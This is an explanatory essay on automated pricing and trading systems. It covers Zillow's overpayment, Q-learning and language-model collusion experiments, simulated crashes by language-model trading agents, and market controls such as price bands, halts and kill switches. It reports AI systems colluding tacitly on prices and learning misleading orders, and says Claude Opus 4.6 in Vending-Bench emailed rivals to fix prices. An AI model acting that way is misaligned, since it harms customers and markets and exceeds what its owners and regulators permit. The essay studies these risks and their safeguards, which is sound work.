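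Court documents from a shareholders' lawsuit describe a good deal of human judgement in Zillow's home buying, which is often told as the story of an algorithm that paid too much. An order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022) summarizes the shareholders' allegations. They alleged that a pricing expert at first adjusted the computer's estimate of each home's value, and other models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change. In February 2021, they alleged, Zillow began using the computer's estimate as its initial offer in some markets, without the expert's adjustment.

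The allegations about what happened next fit the popular story less well. By mid-2021, Zillow was allegedly missing its targets for buying houses and had concluded that its model underestimated how fast prices were rising. It updated the model and also started "Project Ketchup", which raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% above what the algorithm and the analysts recommended. A later order in the case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), describes purchasing managers raising the algorithm's price by as much as 7%. The judge in 2022 had to assume that the allegations were true and let most of the case proceed, so neither order proves them.

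A rough calculation suggests that the increases, if they happened, could account for between half and nearly all of the overpayment. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. The $304 million reduction is about $31,000 for each home bought. Zillow's sales revenue averaged about $387,000 a home, so an increase of 4% to 8% would be $15,000 to $31,000. The comparison is loose, because the alleged increases began before the quarter and expected resale prices also changed.

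### Choosing one's own errors and being chosen by sellers

Even without Project Ketchup, a company that buys houses based on its own estimates can end up with the ones it overvalued. Suppose 100 houses are each worth $400,000, and the company estimates half of them at $420,000 and the other half at $380,000.

If every house is worth $400,000 and for sale at that price, the company will buy the 50 it has overvalued, because it buys those it thinks are worth more than the price. It pays a fair price but doesn't make the $20,000 profit it expected on each house. This is the optimizer's curse, and the sellers did nothing to cause it.

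If the company instead offers every owner its own estimate, and the owners know what their houses are worth, only the 50 who receive $420,000 will accept. The company now loses $20,000 on each house it buys. Economists call this adverse selection. The better-informed owners have picked out the company's errors, without any search by the company. Rival buyers can have a similar effect even when owners know little, because an owner with several offers will usually take the one from the most optimistic bidder.

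Adjusting estimates towards the average helps with random errors, but it can't reveal what only the owner knows. The owner of a house with hidden damp will gladly accept an average price that the owner of an unusually sound house would refuse. A buyer has to allow for this by offering less or inspecting more. Neither Zillow's announcement nor the court orders show how much Zillow lost because sellers knew more than it did. Barton's explanation points to a different mistake, a wrong forecast for the whole market, which would inflate the estimated value of every house at once, as with the guess about the oil field.

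### Being misled by an error and seeking one out

Both cases are weaker evidence about optimizers than they are reputed to be. HanMag's program did look for profitable trades, but it probably failed because a limit was missing, and it is unclear whether the ruinous trades scored well on any estimate. At Zillow, the models predicted prices, and people allegedly raised the offers to meet a purchasing target. Those purchases helped meet the target but hurt profit. This is a common result of a poorly chosen objective, but here managers were pursuing the objective rather than an automated system.

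People ended both failures, and neither firm's software bypassed a correction or resisted being stopped. HanMag's employee acted within three minutes, which was too late to save the firm. Zillow's executives took months, but the company still had $3.2 billion in cash and investments when they closed its home-buying business.

The mathematics is stronger evidence than either case, because it shows how a program can seem to seek out errors without being designed to. Suppose each option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a data error that makes it look better than every option without one. A program that picks the best-looking of ten options has about a 1% chance of choosing one with such an error. With 1,000 options the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The program follows the same instruction each time and has no information about which options contain errors.

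This supports part of the AI risk argument, since a wider search can make a fixed model's mistakes more harmful without changing the program's goal. But a wider search also finds options that really are better. In the earlier example where k was 0.2, each extra dollar of apparent profit brought 20 cents of real profit on average, so more searching increased both the disappointment and the expected gain before costs. Apparent profit from a misplaced decimal point brings no real profit. A simple limit will catch such an error if the result is absurd enough, but it will miss a false profit of believable size.

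## Experiments with systems that learn to price and trade

Most of the programs behind the famous accidents followed fixed rules or had malfunctioned, so the accidents provide little evidence about systems that search for profitable actions. Researchers can study such systems directly by running learning programs in a simulated market. They can also rerun the market with one condition changed, which nobody can do with the flash crash.

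### How a program learns a price by trial and error

Much of this research uses Q-learning, the method that van Hasselt modified to reduce the optimizer's curse. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation. The program repeats four steps:

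1. It finds the row for the current situation.
2. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value in that row, but sometimes takes a random one to gather information.
3. It records the profit and the new situation.
4. It adjusts the Q-value of the action it took, using this formula:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much a profit in the next round is worth compared with the same profit now. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and the Q-value for some price is 6.00. The program charges that price, earns 0.30, and arrives in a situation whose highest Q-value is 6.20. The new Q-value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03.

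The formula has no explicit term for competitors, but if the "situation" includes a rival's latest price, the program can learn that some of its own prices tend to be followed by unprofitable rounds.

### Two programs that kept prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two of these programs in a simulated market for similar products. Each unit cost 1 to make. Two sellers competing in a single round would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93. Each program could choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its table had a row for each possible pair of prices from the previous round and a column for each price it could choose, which gave 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about their customers.

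At first, the programs chose prices at random, and the random choices slowly became rarer. In the main version, random choices made up 67% of the total after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. A run ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of settings and ran each 1,000 times.

On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, the programs scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across the settings. They scored 0.85 in the main version, which is about 44% more profit than under competition. The score was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

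In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. High prices alone do not establish it, so economists also look for a reason why no seller undercuts the others. Calvano and his co-authors therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round and watched what followed.

In the runs where both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, one was forced to cut its price to 1.60. The market's demand formula implies that this would raise its profit for that round from about 0.32 to 0.36. In the next round, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 and the first charged nearly the same, which would leave each with a profit of only about 0.25. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases.

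The programs learned to retaliate without being programmed to do so. The high prices nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices or set them to maximize only the current round's profit, so the retaliation largely explains those prices.

### Too slow to matter, or not collusion at all?

At mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argued in *Artificial Collusion* that such results gave no reason for alarm. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away is worth only 0.6% of the same profit today, so the rewards of collusion arrive far too late to matter under the programs' own objective.

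Calvano and his co-authors had acknowledged that the time scale was an open problem. They pointed out that profits started to rise long before the programs settled, and that firms could do much of the training in simulation. But what a program learns with one partner transfers poorly to another. When the researchers paired programs that had trained separately, the profit measure fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

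The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both firms must adopt the same algorithm at the same time, with the same settings and list of prices. The critics think this much coordination would itself require a cartel agreement. They also found that a simple alternative pricing rule outperformed Q-learning, which would give a firm good reason to switch.

The critics also question whether the programs collude at all. Den Boer and his co-authors showed that strategies with no collusive purpose can produce the same dip and recovery after a forced price cut. The economist Xavier Lambin argues that prices rise simply because the programs learn at the same time, and that the apparent punishments are spurious. Other researchers found that prices became competitive when programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged.

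Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accepted part of this criticism in their reply, *Algorithmic collusion*. They tested programs with no memory, which cannot retaliate and so have no basis for collusion. Some started with unrealistically high Q-values and tried new prices only as those values fell. These programs settled on high prices because they did not discover that undercutting would be profitable. Programs that explored at random almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost. The researchers concluded that collusion can be spurious under the first method but is genuine in their own experiment, which used random exploration and memory.

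They also acknowledged that their programs lower prices after a rival raises its price, as well as after a rival cuts it, a puzzle other researchers had noticed. A seller trying to protect high prices has little obvious reason to cut its price when a rival raises one. This behavior gives the critics some support, although it does not explain why the high prices nearly vanish when the programs have no memory.

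### German petrol stations

Evidence from real shops could show whether these experimental results matter in practice. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied petrol stations in Germany, where automated pricing software became widely available around 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred this from sudden changes in pricing patterns, such as a station changing its prices much more often.

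In the 2020 version of the study, adopting the software raised profit margins by an average of 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

This pattern fits tacit collusion well, because software that merely helped a station judge its customers better should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors. However, the petrol data cannot confirm the mechanism in the simulations. Calvano and colleagues note that field studies of this kind typically can't identify why prices are high. The petrol researchers and Calvano's team wrote an overview together, *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021).

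The stations' software may have learned to retaliate, which would mean it found collusion by searching. The other possibilities, which involve no such discovery, are that its designers wrote a fixed rule to match a rival's price increases or that the software misjudged demand. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, who analyzed the airline spiral, showed in 2015 that pricing systems whose models ignore competitors can overcharge by mistake because they underestimate how many customers a higher price will drive away.

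### Language models as sellers

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have already learned from huge amounts of text and need no long training in a particular market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in nearly the same market that Calvano's team had used. In each of 300 rounds, two copies of the model separately received up to 100 rounds of price history and their own notes from the previous round, then wrote new notes and set their prices. The researchers instructed each copy to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars.

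The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other encouraged experimentation and noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the first version, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. With the second version, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Models given the first version also answered correctly when asked whether lower prices increase sales, so missing knowledge does not explain the difference.

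To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and her co-authors reran early rounds of finished runs after replacing a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set a higher price. This is good evidence that such notes affect prices, but only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars, so such notes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The researchers also told the model to prefer early profits to later ones, which according to economic theory should weaken collusion. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the model's plans mentioned price wars more often than before.

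In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, and the first set of instructions. GPT-5.2's average price was 1.79, and its profit was a little under halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. After two years of progress, the model still tended to price above the competitive level, but less strongly than GPT-4 had. These results do not support a simple prediction that more capable models will collude more.

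The results also depend on the model. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran the same experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. With the first instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive level. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), collusive prices are also harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than another, because the impatient one has more to gain from undercutting.

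Other experiments gave the models more ways to avoid competing. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes one in which language models managed firms that sold several products. The models divided the market by specializing, without exchanging messages.

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. In one version, it competes with other models and can email them. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had used email to organize a price-fixing agreement with its competitors, which is explicit collusion. The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, but nobody had suggested price fixing. A program that could only choose among 15 prices could not have proposed such an agreement. A few runs reported by one company are not enough to establish how often models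 would do this.

Companies have begun using generative AI to set real prices. Fish and her co-authors list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the adopters. None of the experiments shows that these companies' tools keep prices high.

### Trading programs that learn to collude or mislead

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji ran a similar experiment with simulated traders who had private information about what an asset was worth. Such traders profit most as a group if each trades cautiously, because aggressive trading reveals their information through the price. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) reports that the simulated traders learned to earn more than competition would allow, without any agreement, communication or intent.

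Some programs traded cautiously as long as prices suggested that the others were doing the same, and retaliated when prices moved too far. Others traded cautiously because of a learning error. An aggressive trade sometimes loses money through bad luck, and a program that then lowers its estimate of how profitable such trades are may rarely try them again. If every program makes this error, they all trade cautiously and their joint profits rise.

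Whether the collusion was genuine or spurious, prices reflected less of what the traders knew, and liquidity fell. The distinction may therefore matter little to other people in the market, who are harmed either way. It matters more to a regulator, because a program that retaliates needs a different remedy from one that has explored too little.

Aldridge and Krawciw also describe later simulations in which programs that learn to trade faced a price bubble. Depending on market conditions, the programs either failed to coordinate, which steadied prices, or learned to ride the bubble together, which made the market less stable.

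Programs may also learn the kind of deception that prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao of building into his software. The finance researchers Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas modelled a market-making program that learns from its profits. They found conditions under which it would learn to place misleading orders, including some it would prefer to leave unfilled. It would do this more often if its owner tolerated larger inventories. Nasdaq data suggested that real markets can meet these conditions. But the researchers did not observe a live program learning to do this, so their result shows only that learning from profit alone can reinforce the tactic.

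### Has anyone blocked a tactic and waited?

To test directly for the nearest unblocked strategy problem, researchers would let a system learn a profitable but unwanted tactic, block it, and check whether the system switches to a close substitute. None of these pricing and trading studies does this, though several come close.

A Q-learning program with no memory of past prices cannot retaliate when a rival cuts its price. When Calvano's team removed this memory from programs that explored at random, prices fell almost to the competitive level, and the programs found no other way to keep them high. A skeptic can count this as a fix that held, but the programs could only choose a price from a short list, so they had little room to find another way, as in Arbital's example of noughts and crosses.

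Garra tested three remedies on language models, which can reason about prices in more varied ways. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Charging the models expected damages made overpricing less profitable and brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another active seller had the strongest effect. These results favor changing incentives over issuing warnings. Garra reported only how prices changed, so it is unclear whether the models that still overcharged after the warning had found a different way to do so.

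A better test would use a program with many possible actions, such as one that can place, change and cancel orders of any size in several markets. If the program learned to spoof, researchers could penalize one recognizable form of spoofing, let it continue learning, and count how many more penalties were needed before it stopped using similar tricks.

### Many similar traders and one false headline

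Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, tested whether accounts traded by language models might all sell together if many of them use similar models and receive the same news. This danger doesn't depend on learning. People are beginning to let language models trade for them, and the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026.

The researchers first asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash what they would do with 300 shares. They varied the recent price movement and sometimes added an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company. After this report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding. Without the report, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it had already lost money. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation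 but also bought shares after other falls.

Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 simulated agents into a market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, buying or selling at the rates measured for one of the models. The market also contained "value traders", who together bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

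Speed mattered because the price falls until the value traders buy shares as fast as they are being sold. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, and the value traders buy that many at about $97.50. If 400 agents sell the same number of shares within four minutes, they sell 500 a second, and the price must fall to about $93.75. In the simulation it fell further, to about $90.40 on average, probably because the agents sold in large blocks and liquidity shrank as prices became more volatile.

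The researchers also simulated a crash like the one in 2010, caused by a large sell program outside the group of agents. The program alone lowered the price by 9.2%. The price fell 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents in the market and 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents. Luna agents made no difference because they did not react to falling prices.

Two controls outside the models removed most or all of the effect. A fast halt blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell unusually far within a minute. A hard loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it lost 3% of its position. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

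| Controls | False headline | Crash like 2010's |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt only | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit only | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The loss limit alone was less reliable after a false headline, because many agents sold before they had lost anything. The limit worked partly because it stopped agents from trading instead of selling their shares for them. When the researchers replaced it with an automatic sale at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, as each wave of sales pushed more agents past the threshold. Stop-loss orders could have had the same effect in 2010.

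In 300 runs with the false headline, a simulated version of the trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks never started. The pause depends on how the current price compares with a five-minute average, and the agents sold gradually enough that the average fell too. The pause did start in the 2010-style crash, where it limited the price fall to 12.9% with 400 DeepSeek agents.

### Settings that made the crash less likely

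The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends heavily on the design of the market. In the original setup, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a fall of at least 5% in about nine out of ten runs with a false headline. With twice as many value traders, or with liquidity that did not shrink during the fall, 200 agents never caused a fall that large, but 400 always did. Giving the 200 agents five different investing styles reduced the share of runs with such a fall to 4%.

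Agents that acted at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, did much less damage. Four hundred of them caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders also protected the market from 200 agents but not from 400. In a market ten times as deep, a crash took about 3,000 agents. These variations suggest that diversity and slower selling raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but that enough agents can still cause one.

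In most runs, the agents repeated the choices the models had made in the survey. To check this shortcut, the researchers ran 15 simulations in which Luna made new decisions for every agent during the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 14 of them, the same number as with the recorded choices. The shortcut is therefore reasonable for Luna, but these runs did not test whether the models would learn to ignore false headlines after losing money on them.

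The simulation probably overstates the benefit of the fast halt. Its value traders keep buying however far the price falls, so blocking the agents mainly removes sellers. In 2010, by contrast, many of the systems that paused had been supplying liquidity. The halt also had a drawback in calm markets, where it stopped 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour.

### When the owner has no reason to object

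On the first of the five questions, the Q-learning programs clearly searched. They compared actions by their estimated profit and discovered retaliation without being told about it. Language models are harder to classify, because they may be weighing alternatives or imitating what people have written about pricing. Wang and Saxena's agents did not search at all, so their crashes, like the flash crash, are evidence about similar programs acting together, not about edge instantiation.

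The harmful action often scored well on the program's own objective. If Calvano's team is right, high prices were close to the best each program could do, given how its rival would respond. This fits Russell's argument, since the objective left out customers' costs and customers paid more. The result was less extreme than edge instantiation suggests, because most prices stayed below the monopoly level. Wang and Saxena's agents, by contrast, did badly for their investors. After the false headline, 400 of them left their investors with losses of about 5%. When the bad news was true, they also did worse than investors who simply held their shares.

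Collusion is a harder case for the skeptic than the cucumber dish because a pricing program can harm outsiders while satisfying its owner. Operations research relies on a client who suffers from a bad plan, and the snack bar's owner rejected the dish because he would have had to sell it. A shopkeeper whose program has learned to keep prices high sees profits rise and has no reason to ask for a correction. Customers and regulators could object, but they see neither the program nor its objective.

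None of the studies establishes that a system circumvented a fix, and none reports a program acting to avoid being stopped. The pricing programs could only choose prices, so they had no way to resist. Both behaviors are more feasible in Vending-Bench, because a model that can write emails could look for another way to reach an agreement if its first attempt failed.

The pricing experiments produced no visible failure that would prompt someone to step in. High prices lasted until the researchers ended the run, and the German stations' margins stayed high without causing an incident that would make staff investigate. In the simulated crashes, by contrast, a crude automatic halt worked within minutes without having to detect that the headline was false.

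## The automatic limits that replaced human review

The fast halt and the loss limit in Wang and Saxena's simulation resemble controls that real markets already have. Most of these controls work automatically because a person would be too slow. Everbright's program sent its mistaken orders in only two seconds.

People still set the limits, but they do so in advance and revise them after something goes wrong. Until a trading firm's staff notice a problem, the limits are the firm's only protection.

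| Control | Where it acts | What triggers it | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | At the broker or trading firm, before an order leaves | An order or total exposure above a preset amount | Set the limit and approve exceptions |
| Price band | On all American exchanges, one share at a time | A price too far from its recent average | Set the percentage |
| Market-wide halt | On all American share and share-option exchanges | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | Set the percentages |
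| Kill switch | At the trading firm or the exchange | Usually a person's decision | Decide when to use it |
| Trade cancellation | At the exchange, after the trade | A price far from the rest of the market | Set guidelines and review trades |

### Limits inside the trading firm

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), covers brokers that trade on an exchange or let customers trade through them. A broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

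Knight Capital needed the limit on the total, because its individual trades were small. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes. If they grew at a steady rate, a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with losses of roughly $7 million instead of $460 million.

The SEC published the rule in November 2010, and it was in force when Knight failed in August 2012. A legal duty to have a limit therefore does not ensure that the limit works. The rule requires only "appropriate" thresholds, which each broker chooses for itself.

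FINRA, which oversees American brokers, still finds gaps in their automatic limits. *Market Access Rule*, part of FINRA's 2026 report on its inspections, lists missing limits and limits set too high for the firm's business among the problems. Some firms exempted certain types of order from their price checks. Others had no adequate procedure for returning a limit to normal after a temporary increase. Citigroup had the same weakness when it loosened a threshold in March 2020 and left it there. FINRA doesn't say how many firms had each problem, so its list can't show how common the problems are.

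European rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. It also requires a "throttle" that disables a trading system after a preset number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight's router averaged 19,000 executions per customer order. At that rate, a throttle set at 1,000 would have stopped it in about two and a half minutes, even if nobody understood the fault.

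Here too, firms have not always applied the rules well. A mistaken order by Citigroup caused a flash crash in Nordic share markets in 2022, and European regulators responded with a joint review of pre-trade controls in 2024. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, most firms had these controls, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

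### Kill switches and cancelled trades

RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that lets a firm cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. The firm must be able to identify the program or trader behind each order, and its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A companion regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires exchanges to cancel a firm's orders on request if the firm can't do so itself. That would help a firm in the position of Everbright, whose traders reportedly had to pull out the power cord.

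A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, and it usually depends on a person deciding to use it. Min and Borch describe how long that decision took at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose trading strategies come from machine learning. In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables connecting the firm to its American markets. The trading program ran on a computer next to the exchange's computer near Chicago and kept working normally, but staff in London could no longer monitor it at full speed.

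Tyler Capital tried a slower monitoring tool, decided it wasn't good enough and activated the kill switch. This took almost 30 minutes. Min and Borch think most firms would react much faster to a critical fault, and nothing was wrong with Tyler Capital's program. Still, Tyler Capital was an unusually careful firm following a prepared procedure, and Knight lost $460 million in about 45 minutes.

Cancelling trades is the only remedy that works after they have been made. In 2010, the exchanges chose their cancellation threshold only after the crash. Cboe's *Limit Up/Limit Down FAQ* (2020), from a company that runs several American exchanges, gives guidelines fixed in advance: 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% between $25 and $50, and 3% above that. Publishing the thresholds helps a trader who buys during a crash predict which purchases will stand. But a firm cannot count on cancellation, as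 HanMag's case showed.

### How a price band moves

The flash crash led American regulators to introduce price bands for individual shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down. The plan forbids trades too far from a reference price, normally the average price of trades over the past five minutes. For shares above $3, the permitted distance is 5% for large companies and 10% for most others. The limit for large companies doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

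If a large company's reference price is $25, its shares can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the five-minute average falls to $24.80, the band doesn't move, because the reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. If the average falls to $24.60, the band moves to between $23.37 and $25.83.

If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.37, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if, in that time, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel their offers. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and reopens with an auction.

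These rules would have prevented the strangest trades of 2010. With a reference price of $40, nobody could have sold Accenture below $38. A one-cent bid could still sit in the order book, but no order could trade with it. Other exchanges must also wait for the main exchange to reopen, so programs can't send their orders elsewhere as they did during the flash crash. If the auction doesn't produce a price within a set range, the exchange widens the range and extends the auction by five minutes.

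Because the band follows the price, it stops sudden falls but not steady ones. If a share loses 1% a minute and trades are evenly spread, the five-minute average is about 2.5% above the latest price. The delay in updating the reference price widens the gap to about 3.5%, which is still inside the band. The share could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause. The simulated false headline caused no pause for the same reason.

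### Halting the whole market

Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close, so a slow decline can trigger them. If the index closed at 5,000, trading stops for 15 minutes when the index falls to 4,650 and again at 4,350. At 4,000, trading ends for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by American exchanges and their advisers, traces the history of these thresholds. The exchanges introduced the halts in 1988, after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. A fall of about 4.5% first triggered the halts in October 1997, stopping trading for half an hour. Prices dropped again after the restart, and a total fall of about 7% closed the market for the day. The industry decided that these thresholds were too low and raised them to 10%, 20%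 and 30%. The Dow later fell about 9% in the flash crash without triggering a halt, and the exchanges lowered the thresholds to their present levels.

This looks a lot like the operations research cycle, except that people corrected the limit instead of the trade, and each correction came after the harm.

### Funds without prices, August 2015

The price bands worked poorly on the morning of 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower. Safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of many shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports the regulator's finding that nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds did not start trading there at the open. Traders normally judge what a fund is worth from the prices of the shares it holds. Without those prices, some funds fell far below the value of their holdings,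 and the swings triggered 1,278 trading pauses.

Most of the pauses involved funds. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* quoted an estimate of more than 1,000, or about 85% of the day's total. Each pause probably made it even harder to compare a fund with its shares, since either might not be trading. But delayed openings in New York can't fully explain the extreme swings, because the SEC also found them in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, whose companies are all listed on Nasdaq.

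### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide halts worked better when the COVID-19 pandemic sent prices down in 2020. The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on March 9, 12, 16 and 18. Each time, more than 9,000 securities stopped trading as planned, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end.

The parts that depended on people or on other markets were slower. CME's staff halted trading in the related futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. They were about a minute late each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the gaps. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts.

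The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and FINRA, and its advisers included large trading firms, so the people who ran the system were also judging it. The group said price quotes became about as steady after the halts as they had been in January. Its more detailed discussion supports this mainly for exchange-traded funds, while quotes for ordinary shares became only as steady as on other turbulent days that spring.

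An independent study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found more mixed results. Prices were more volatile and bid-ask spreads wider immediately after trading resumed, but the halts also increased trading and encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most. The study found that, on balance, the halts helped stabilize the market.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

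A trading halt could cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. If traders expect a halt soon, those who want to sell may hurry to do so first, which pushes the price towards the threshold for the halt. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

At the start of January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, and regulators then withdrew it. A committee advising the SEC saw some evidence that selling had intensified as the fall in Chinese shares approached 7%, and suggested raising the first American threshold to 10%.

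The evidence from March 2020 suggests the opposite. Researchers at the WFE, the trade association for the world's exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the American halts. The MWCB Working Group also noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%. After the halts on other days, it fell further, once to 12.18%, but never reached 13%.

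This evidence is useful, but there isn't much of it. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, including the one on 16 March, which came after one second, so traders had little time during normal hours to rush to trade before a halt. The market approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March.

The two countries' results may also be compatible. In China, the threshold that ended trading for the day was only two percentage points below the one that first paused it. The American thresholds of 1997 were similarly close, and observers thought this might have added to the selling after the first halt. In 2020, an American trader who had not sold before the 7% halt would normally wait only 15 minutes. A trader has more reason to panic when the next halt may last until the following day. The MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about what would happen near the 20% threshold,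 because the market has never come close to it under the current rules.

### Price jumps too fast for people

All these controls allow smaller disturbances. The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for jumps that ended before a person could respond. They found 18,520 cases in which a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8%, in less than 1.5 seconds. Min and Borch, citing this research and work by Golub and colleagues, give an average of about 14 small flash crashes every trading day, though Johnson's total also includes upward jumps.

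Johnson's team saw the jumps as a sign that trading programs were interacting in a new way, beyond human control. The number of jumps alone cannot establish that, because one large order can use up the offers at ten successive prices within a fraction of a second without any other program reacting. Golub and his co-authors blamed market rules and the splitting of trading among many exchanges, in particular a type of order that sweeps through several exchanges at once.

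A 0.8% jump would also be far too small to trigger today's price bands, and most such jumps probably matter only to people trading at that moment. The data show that many price movements begin and end before anyone can intervene. Because the data predate the bands, they can't show whether the newer controls made these events rarer.

### When every firm is careful

Min and Borch warn that careful firms can make the whole market less stable, based partly on the data that trading firms received during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Firms buy fast price data directly from each exchange and check it against a slower public feed. That day, the New York Stock Exchange's direct data was about 0.008 seconds late on average, but its public data for some shares was more than 20 seconds late. Firms' systems detected the mismatch and stopped trading, as they were designed to.

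Many of the firms paused trading at the same time because they were checking the same data feed. Regulators thought these pauses were not a dominant cause of the crash, while Aldrich and his co-authors gave the data problems more weight.

The argument also applies to stop-loss orders, which can trigger one another as prices fall. Other traders cannot see these orders until they are triggered, so no firm can know how many are set just below the current price. RTS 6 requires firms to ensure they can shut down their programs without disrupting the market. A firm can test whether its own shutdown would be disruptive, but not what would happen if all its competitors shut down at the same time.

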